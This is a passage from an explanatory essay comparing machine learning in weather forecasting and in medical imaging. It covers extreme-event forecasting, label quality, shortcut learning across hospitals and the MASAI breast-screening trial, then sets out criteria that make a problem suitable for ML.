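In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI-based systems into operation on 17 December 2025. They came out of a project in which NOAA retrained and fine-tuned GraphCast. The single-forecast system uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing than its physics-based counterpart and finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better at longer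 lead times. However, the first version predicts their strength less well, according to NOAA's announcement, reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*.

NOAA's other two systems are ensembles. One has 31 members, all produced by AI, and NOAA says it stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer. The other combines AI members with members from the physics model, and CDO Magazine reports that it consistently outperformed either approach alone in NOAA's tests. If that holds up, the physics model contributes something that the AI members lack. All these results come from the services that run the systems.

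### Storms stronger than any in training

Rare events hardly affect an average score, so a model could beat the physics forecasts on most targets and still fail in the worst storms. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model similar to GraphCast. They cut every moment when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three levels on the hurricane scale. For comparison, they trained one version on the full data and another on data with the same amount removed at random but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

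All the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, as they did the paths of cyclones, which depend mainly on large-scale winds that aren't rare. But the version trained without strong storms badly underestimated how intense the Category 5 cyclones would become. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the other two versions showed the pressure dropping below 970 hPa, the threshold the researchers used for Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

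The training data included many cases of equally low pressure outside the tropics. These didn't help, probably because storms there get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Sun and colleagues trained one version of their model without strong storms in the western Pacific and another without them in the North Atlantic. Both predicted that Category 5 storms in the missing region would intensify, and the first matched the fully trained model on 3 of 13 Pacific storms. In a university press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, called the result encouraging and unexpected. The team concluded that similar events elsewhere also helped with the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was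 unprecedented there.

Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts for a basic physical balance in cyclones. Away from the surface, the inward pull of low pressure should balance the outward forces on the rotating air: g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV, where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. ERA5's storms satisfy the equation. FourCastNet's storms did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, with or without strong storms in the model's training data. This imbalance therefore doesn't by itself explain why only one version failed on intensity.

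Newer models are better at forecasting cyclones, though mostly at predicting their tracks. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 cyclones of hurricane strength. In about 90 per cent of cases across 41 storms from 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physics ensemble did. It still underestimated peak winds, while the physics ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. The study tested rare storms rather than storms stronger than any in training, so it doesn't overturn the FourCastNet result.

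### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for real events beyond the training record. They took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid point and calendar month, then found every later value in 2018 and 2020 that exceeded them. For 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. (These are not separate events, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points and on several days.)

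Across all weather, most of the AI models had lower errors than HRES, as in earlier studies. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had lower errors than GraphCast and two other AI models at nearly all lead times, with the largest advantage in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the AI models fitting past data, while HRES solves physical equations that still apply at unprecedented temperatures.

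Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell is misleading, because a forecaster who predicted a heat record every day would score very well. Zhang and colleagues knew this and ran other tests that take false alarms into account, which also favoured HRES. A later paper that Zhang co-wrote, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared three AI models with HRES on records in 2022. HRES tended to win when only record events counted, but the AI models generally won on scores that emphasise extremes and also penalise false alarms. HRES lost points mainly for false alarms, and the AI models mainly for missed records.

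Wessel and colleagues object that the AI models in these comparisons were trained on squared error, so each forecast estimates the average of many possible futures. HRES forecasts a single possible future, which can include an extreme that averaging would remove. They therefore compared two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability of a record and o is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's score for records by 24 per cent, and GenCast by 21 per cent. Between 39 and 45 per cent of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

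Part of that gap comes from errors that are easy to correct. When Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physics ensemble with a simple statistical method of the kind many weather services use, the ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent of records. Its Brier score was still worse than the AI models' scores.

The result also depends on which data count as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimates contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. For extremes, then, the ready-made answers available to weather models depend partly on the system that estimated them. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI models clearly beat the physics ensemble when scored against the operational estimates, on which their developers had fine-tuned them. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.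 Against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, both AI models won again, by 7 to 19 per cent.

For record heat in 2022, the AI ensembles did no worse than the physics ensemble, although Zhang and colleagues had expected them to struggle too, because they learn from the same history. The study covers only heat in one year, so it doesn't show how the ensembles would do on record cold, wind or rain. The success on heat may also be compatible with the failure on cyclones. A record temperature for London in July is often ordinary somewhere else, so a model that can transfer what it learned between regions has trained on something similar. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones worldwide from the training data, so their model had nothing similar to learn from.

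### Climate projection

Climate projection deals with the same atmosphere and physical laws as weather forecasting, but it predicts something different. A forecast gives the temperature in London next Tuesday, while a projection estimates how often London will pass 40 °C in the 2070s if emissions follow a certain path.

Feedback on climate projections therefore takes far longer. Biegert and colleagues could check forecasts from 708 starting times in a single year, but a projection of the average climate from 2071 to 2100 can be checked only once, after 2100. Past data offer few substitutes. Climate scientists usually average over about 30 years, and ERA5, as Lam and colleagues describe it, goes back only to 1959, which is enough for two such periods that don't overlap.

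Warming will also take conditions outside the recorded range. Weather models face a mild form of this problem, which their developers can deal with by retraining. Lam and colleagues found that versions of GraphCast trained on data up to 2020 forecast 2021 better than a version whose data ended in 2017. Developers can't retrain a model on the climate of the 2070s, because no observations of it exist yet. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that AI weather models still forecast fairly well in a changed climate, but those forecasts start from a known state of the warmer atmosphere and extend only a few days.

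Developers can instead train an AI model, called an emulator, on the output of physics-based climate models, which can simulate a warmer world. A held-out test then measures how well the emulator imitates the simulation, so reproducing the simulation's errors counts as correct. The main advantage of an emulator is speed, which makes it possible to run the same decades many times and estimate how common rare events will be. But if the emulator has the soft ceiling that Sun and colleagues found in FourCastNet, it would produce too few of the strongest storms no matter how many times it was run.

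## What did medical imaging systems have to work with?

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) describe a typical diagnostic imaging system in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*. The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. It takes a photograph of the back of the eye and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of five grades of severity. Its operators choose a threshold and refer any patient whose number is above it to a specialist.

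### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Suppose two sick patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients get 0.6, 0.45 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags one of the two sick patients and one of the three healthy ones, so its sensitivity is 50 per cent and its specificity 67 per cent. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags both sick patients but also two healthy ones, so sensitivity rises to 100 per cent and specificity falls to 33 per cent.

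Researchers can compare systems without choosing a threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) for every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and the sick patient has the higher number in four of them, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system scores 1. The retinopathy system scored 0.986 for detecting mild or worse disease.

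The AUC counts missed diagnoses and false alarms equally, but doctors don't. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a missed pneumonia can delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead only to unnecessary antibiotics and extra cost. The AUC also does not account for how common the disease is, which matters a great deal in screening.

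### A good test that gives mostly false alarms

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 80 of them have cancer. An AI system with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent reads their mammograms. If its scores for women with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is above 0.96. It flags 72 of the 80 women with cancer and 992 of the 9,920 without it. Of the 1,064 women it flags, only 6.8 per cent have cancer.

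That percentage is the positive predictive value:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. In a clinic where 30 per cent of the patients have cancer, for every 10,000 women tested, the same system would flag 2,700 with cancer and 700 without it, so 79 per cent of the flagged women would have cancer (the PPV). In the screening programme, specificity would have to reach about 99.3 per cent for half of the flagged women to have cancer.

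### Labels from readers

Hospitals and clinics produce many images as part of routine care. Krause and colleagues trained their system on more than 1.6 million photographs from about 239,000 people, but reliable labels are much harder to get than images.

The most direct way to label an image is to ask a specialist, but specialists disagree. Researchers often measure agreement between two readers with kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of images on which the readers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.6. Krause and colleagues cite earlier studies of retinopathy in which kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

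They also asked three retina specialists to grade a set of photographs separately, then discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each specialist alone had found only 74 to 82 per cent of the cases that the group finally graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three found 88 per cent, and the rest were found only in discussion. Some disagreements were over dust or lens marks that looked like disease. Others arose because the official definitions leave the boundaries between grades vague.

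Having specialists relabel all the training photographs would have cost too much. Krause and colleagues therefore trained on ordinary grades and used consensus grades for the final test and for the 3,737 images on which they compared designs. The better grades made it easier to see which designs worked. For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images seemed to improve the AUC by less than 1 per cent when the system was scored against a majority vote. When it was scored against the consensus, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984.

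On the five-grade scale, the finished system agreed with the consensus about as closely as individual ophthalmologists did. This kind of test can't show that a system is better than the specialists who set the answers, because if it correctly spotted disease that all three had missed, that would count as an error.

### Labels mined from reports

For chest X-rays, researchers avoided most of the relabelling by using reports radiologists had already written. Software labelled ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), by searching the reports for the names of diseases and for phrases ruling them out. *CheXpert* (2019) describes a similar set of 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital, with an extra label for uncertain findings. The Stanford set includes a label for pneumonia, even though doctors also need to know the patient's symptoms to diagnose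 it.

The labelling software makes mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report that concludes there is nothing to suggest pneumonia, yet the software labelled the image as pneumonia. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label. He used both a generous standard, which accepted any plausible sign of the finding, and one closer to normal clinical practice.

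| Label | Correct by the generous standard | Correct by the clinical standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% |
| Fibrosis | 46% | 26% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% |

Most of the "emphysema" images showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, rather than the lung disease. Other errors would remain even if the software processed every report perfectly, because a report doesn't fully describe the image. A radiologist may write only "no change compared to previous", or leave out a finding that the referring doctor doesn't need.

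In 80 per cent of the images correctly labelled as pneumothorax, the patient already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A system could score well by detecting drains and then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner's check is one radiologist's opinion, but Rafferty and Rajan had two other radiologists review labels from CheXpert and another large dataset, and both reviewers also disagreed with many of the labels. Developers may not notice such errors because the test images usually get their labels from the same software, so a system that has learned the software's mistakes scores higher by repeating them.

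### Biopsies and later cancers

A biopsy gives a much firmer answer than an opinion about an image. Transpara, a commercial system for reading mammograms, was developed with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The labels for more than 10,000 cancers in that collection are based on biopsy results. The collection also includes earlier mammograms on which the cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it.

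Doctors take biopsies only when they already suspect cancer, so for most women the only way to check a screening result is to wait and see whether cancer develops. A cancer that appears between a clear screening result and the next appointment is called an interval cancer. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening.

Even a later cancer does not give a clear label for the earlier image. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme. In 82 cases, radiologists found no sign of cancer on the earlier mammogram, even in retrospect. Labelling those images "healthy" would prevent a system from learning any faint signs that people overlook, but labelling them "cancer" might train it on images in which there was nothing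 to see.

### Pneumonia detection in other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The network had probably learned to tell the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

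The researchers also trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of X-rays from these two hospitals. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network could also tell apart portable X-rays from two departments at Mount Sinai. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

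To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5 per cent overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they raised the rate to 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and cut it to 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the network's shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on the held-out X-rays but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

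The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the original network's AUC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at only one of the hospitals did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital, although each did worse at the other hospital.

The Indiana result also shows that when a disease is rare, most of a system's alarms can be false. With the threshold set low enough to catch 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases, the original network also flagged about 2,900 X-rays without pneumonia, so only 1.3 per cent of its alarms were correct.

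Distribution shift is still a problem for newer networks. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of four public chest X-ray sets, tested them on the other three, and again found substantial drops in performance.

### The COVID-19 models

The pandemic gave developers an urgent problem with no established archive of images. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They covered papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020, and narrowed them down in stages:

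- The search found 2,212 papers.
- Titles and abstracts left 415 that seemed relevant.
- A reading of the full texts left 319.
- A check on how well the papers documented their methods left 61.

The final count was 62 in the version published in 2021, according to the University of Cambridge. None of the models had potential clinical use.

A poorly documented model can still be good, and Roberts and colleagues say their documentation check excluded several high-quality papers. Of the 215 deep learning papers that failed the check, 132 did not adequately explain how the researchers had chosen the final model. The 61 papers that passed are more informative, because the reviewers could see what the developers had done. They judged 54 to have a high risk of bias in at least one area, such as the choice of patients, and the other seven to have an unclear risk in at least one area. In 47 of the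 61, the developers had tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data.

In sixteen papers, developers took comparison images from a collection of pneumonia X-rays, often without noticing that all the patients were children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well just by distinguishing adults from children. Other developers used what the reviewers call "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine older collections under a new name. Someone who trains on one collection and tests on another may not realise that they contain the same images. In one paper, the supposedly independent test set included the data used for training.

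Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which other researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model still "diagnosed" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68, presumably from signs of where each image came from.

Even a sound model would have been hard to prove useful. Many developers compared their models with the laboratory PCR test for the virus, but the labels often came from PCR tests, and a model scored against PCR results can at best match them.

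### The MASAI trial

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians detect disease comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested AI for both in randomised trials. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to standard screening or screening with the AI system Transpara.

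In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fell at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or above, and the radiologists looked at these areas after reading the images without the marks.

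Radiologists made every decision. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the alarm was obviously false, and could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. They could also recall a woman because she had reported a lump. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read mammograms alone.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 338 cancers detected among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the standard group. The detection rate was 29 per cent higher in the AI group, at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Radiologists carried out 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 compared with 109,692). The false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups. In the AI group, 338 of the 1,110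 women recalled had cancer, so about 70 per cent of the recalls were false alarms, even though specificity was 98.5 per cent.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, because detecting more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer were missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88.

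The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met that goal. It did not establish a reduction, because the interval includes 1. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases". This is true of the raw counts, 82 against 93, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

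Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, but a cancer counts as missed in these figures only if it appeared before the next screening. In the AI group, 338 cancers were detected at screening and 82 appeared between screenings (interval cancers), which gives 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 per cent. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening may have found many of the extra cancers at the next appointment, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some might never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

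The types of cancer give some reason for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive (they had grown into surrounding tissue), and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Results from later screening rounds would be a better test. The trial also used one AI system, one make of scanner and one group of 16 radiologists, so other programmes may get different results.

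The results on missed cancers came almost five years after the first woman was screened. Lång and colleagues published a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women in 2023, and the full detection results followed in March 2025, but researchers needed two years of follow-up on each woman to determine whether screening had missed a cancer. They expected to finish the follow-up in December 2024. According to Lund University, all participants had completed it by December 2025, and the results appeared in January 2026.

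### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped create deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

His forecast about accuracy was partly right. Lång and colleagues cite studies of past mammograms in which AI was at least as accurate as breast radiologists. But these studies cover one narrow task, and a good score on past images can be misleading, as it was for the pneumonia and COVID-19 models.

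His advice about training turned out to be poor. Ten years later, breast radiologists are still in short supply, according to Lund University. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a similar shortage in screening programmes, including those that need two radiologists to read every mammogram. Their workload is expected to grow, according to the paper, as new guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

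Hospitals are adopting AI partly because of this shortage. Many Swedish regions now use it in breast screening, and ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that staff shortages were the main reason Sweden and Denmark adopted it. If other programmes saved as many readings as MASAI did, their radiologists would spend far less time on screening. So far, the time saved has gone towards covering staff shortages, and a programme that copied MASAI would still need a radiologist to read every mammogram.

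## Do the three cases share the same features?

Several researchers have published lists of what makes a problem suitable for machine learning. Some were explaining AlphaFold's success, while others were writing about office work or human intuition. The lists overlap enough to be reduced to five features for comparing protein structure, weather and medical imaging.

### The published criteria

Listgarten gives three reasons why protein structure prediction was an "extremely rare event". The problem is easy to define in numbers, enough data already existed to train a complex model, and tests on held-out proteins give a precise score that should carry over to many common uses. She thinks it was arguably the only problem in biology, and possibly in all of science, that DeepMind could have tackled successfully. The claim about all of science goes too far if weather forecasting counts as physics,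 because DeepMind had released its weather model GraphCast a year before she made it.

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis also names three conditions he looks for in a problem: a set of possible answers too large to search by brute force, enough data to learn how that set is laid out (or a simulator to generate more), and a clear objective to minimise or maximise. He counts weather among the problems that qualify. However, a retinopathy system only has to choose among five grades, so the three cases do not all share a vast set of possible answers.

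John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, ranks evaluation above training data because evaluation specifies the goal and measures progress towards it. Lance Martin, an engineer with a background in computational biology, quotes him as saying that "training data is the second most important thing in ML". The quotation is second-hand, but Jumper has made similar points himself. In a talk transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, he called external benchmarks "absolutely critical", since developers overfit their ideas to any benchmark they work with. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), he said that AlphaFold 2 used the same training data as the first AlphaFold because the team chose to enlarge its evaluation data instead.

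His colleagues held similar views. In DeepMind's slides for the 2020 contest, Romera-Paredes, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) called CASP an "ideal experimental setup" for evaluation. Pushmeet Kohli says AI has the greatest impact where evaluation is objective, rapid and scalable, according to the summary in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, were trying to predict which tasks in ordinary jobs machines could take over. Half of their eight criteria concern learning:

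- The task has well-defined inputs and outputs.
- Large digital sets of input-output pairs exist, or someone can create them.
- The task gives clear feedback, with definable goals and metrics.
- The relation being learned does not change rapidly.

The other four criteria are that the task does not require long chains of reasoning from background knowledge, a detailed explanation of each decision, perfect accuracy or physical dexterity. Researchers later expanded the criteria to 23 and scored every task in a large database of occupations, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*.

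In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train AI on that task. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and answers can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. He doesn't require recorded examples, because a system can learn by trying answers and having a program check them. As evidence, he points out that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that most of them are easy to check. But he says that a benchmark whose answers are hard to check would struggle to become popular, which leaves few such benchmarks for comparison.

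The oldest idea is about how people learn. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call an environment kind when the situations people learn from match those in which they use what they learned. In a wicked environment, the two differ systematically, or feedback is missing or misleading. Their example is a New York doctor who felt patients' tongues to diagnose early typhoid and was always right, because his hands were spreading the disease. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist.

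All these writers want a clear way to tell good answers from bad ones. Listgarten, Hassabis, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also require data, unless a simulator can replace it. Only Hogarth's group and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell directly address whether conditions stay the same, and only Wei and Kohli insist on speed. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell published their criteria a year before the first AlphaFold entered CASP, so the agreement about judging answers is not just hindsight. Hassabis, Jumper and Kohli worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent writers.

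### Five features and how to test for them

1. The input and output are settled in advance. Before anyone trains a model, ask two teams to write down exactly what it will receive and what it must return. The problem passes if their answers match.
2. Many recorded examples exist. Count the inputs that already have a correct answer attached, then train one model on all of them and another on a tenth. If both beat the baseline and their scores barely differ, there are enough examples. AlphaFold 2 passes, since a copy trained on 10,000 protein chains did almost as well as one trained on the full archive.
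3. The relation between input and output is stable. Train a model on data from one place or period and test it on another. The problem fails if the score is much worse than on held-out data from the original source.
4. There is an accepted score. Find out whether rival groups report the same number, and whether a better number means a more useful output. A score that passes only one of these checks is not enough.
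5. The feedback delay is short. Measure the time from a prediction to learning whether it was right, then work out how many rounds of correction fit into five years. A forecast for tomorrow allows about 1,800 rounds, a protein structure that takes a year to measure allows five, and a mammogram that needs two years of follow-up allows two.

The result of the fifth test depends on whether the prediction is for an old case, whose answer is already recorded, or a new one. The table separates the two because developers mostly work with old cases and users have only new ones.

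| Feature | Protein structure | Weather | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled input and output | Yes. A sequence goes in and atom positions come out. | Yes. Recent states of the atmosphere go in and a later one comes out. | Mostly. A scan goes in and a grade or risk score comes out, but the boundaries between some grades are vague. |
| Many recorded examples | Yes. Laboratories had measured about 132,000 structures. | Yes. GraphCast had about 57,000 global states to learn from. | Partly. Images are plentiful, but reliable labels are scarce. |
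| Stable relation | Mostly. The chemistry stays the same, but some proteins take several shapes. | Mostly. The physics stays the same, but a model trained without strong cyclones underestimated them. | Not between hospitals. A pneumonia network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at a new site. |
| Accepted score | Yes. Rival groups enter a public contest with a common score. | Mostly. Standard scores exist, but they can rank models differently on record extremes. | Partly. Researchers share the AUC, but it ignores how common a disease is and how harmful a missed case is. |
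| Short delay in development | Yes. The archive already holds the answers. | Yes. Past weather supplies the answers. | Yes, once someone has labelled the images. |
| Short delay in use | No. Measuring a new structure takes months to years. | Yes. The answer arrives within hours or days. | No. A missed cancer may take years to appear. |

Harder versions of the protein and weather problems, such as protein motion or climate projection, would match these features less well. How well imaging matches them also depends on the disease, because a biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer, while diagnosing pneumonia is partly a matter of judgement.

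### What a label means in each case

A protein label is a laboratory measurement. Jumper credits the Protein Data Bank with "very high-quality gatekeeping and curation" in University of Sussex's *The right questions for AI in biological research*. The measurements still contain errors, which limit what a model's score can show. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 out of 100 on about two-thirds of the 2020 targets, and IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14* reports that differences above that level are about as large as the expected experimental errors. A model that went from 95 to 97 might be no closer to the real protein. A measured structure may also capture only one of a flexible protein's shapes, and Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* warns that even measurements aren't always definitive.

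A weather label is a reconstruction made partly by a physics model, and the main baseline, HRES, is a physics forecast from the same centre. The labels therefore share some assumptions with the baseline. Thermometer readings from weather stations are a more independent check, but they cover only scattered places.

In imaging, a label is often a specialist's opinion, which limits what a comparison with specialists can show. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell write that a system that learns by copying people's decisions can combine the knowledge of several people and may outperform each of them, but the group's skill may still limit it. They contrast this with skin cancer, where training on biopsy results can produce programs that diagnose more accurately than doctors.

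Label errors can also make a good system look bad. A perfect reader would disagree with the "pneumonia" labels that Oakden-Rayner judged wrong, and a test that treated those labels as correct would count every disagreement as a missed case.

So a million labelled scans and a million measured proteins would not be equally good evidence, even if both counted as labelled data. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's requirement for large sets of input-output pairs must be combined with their requirement for clear feedback, because a large set of doubtful answers meets only the first.

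### Whether imaging fails on stability

The pneumonia network seems to have failed in Indiana because it relied on a link between hospital and disease that broke down there. When Zech and colleagues varied the disease rates, its score fell sharply in Indiana only if recognising the hospital could help it in training. The link between how the lungs look and disease seems to have held, though there were few Indiana cases.

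Even a network that looked only at the lungs would need some adjustment between hospitals. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given an image are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the strength of the evidence:

P(D | x) / P(not D | x) = [P(x | D) / P(x | not D)] × [P(D) / P(not D)]

Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. In the Mount Sinai X-rays, where 34.2 per cent showed pneumonia, a patient with the shadow would have an 84 per cent chance of having pneumonia. In the NIH X-rays, where the rate was 1.2 per cent, the chance would be 11 per cent. The correct probability for the same image therefore differs between the hospitals. A hospital that knows its own rate can correct for this, but the correction won't stop a model from relying on a shortcut, such as the metal markers beside the patient.

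The relation between a protein's sequence and its structure stays the same when another laboratory measures it under the same conditions. Weather patterns shift as the climate warms, but developers can often keep up. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell argue that what matters is how fast the relation changes compared with how fast new training data arrive. Spam filters work well even though spammers keep changing their methods, partly because new emails arrive faster than the methods change. Weather services likewise get a new estimate of the state of the atmosphere every few hours.

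By this standard, imaging is not stable enough if the aim is a system that works in any hospital. A new scanner can change every image from the day a hospital installs it, but two years may pass before anyone knows which of the new images contained a missed cancer. Imaging may be stable enough within one screening programme that keeps the same scanners and similar patients. The MASAI trial is consistent with that, but it did not test what happens when the equipment changes.

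### Feedback in development and feedback in use

All three kinds of system get fast feedback during training because somebody did the slow work beforehand. Wei calls this front-loading. A competition mathematics problem may be hard to check from scratch, but it is trivial to check with an answer key, and the Protein Data Bank served as an answer key for AlphaFold. Wei's example of the opposite is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence, though finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

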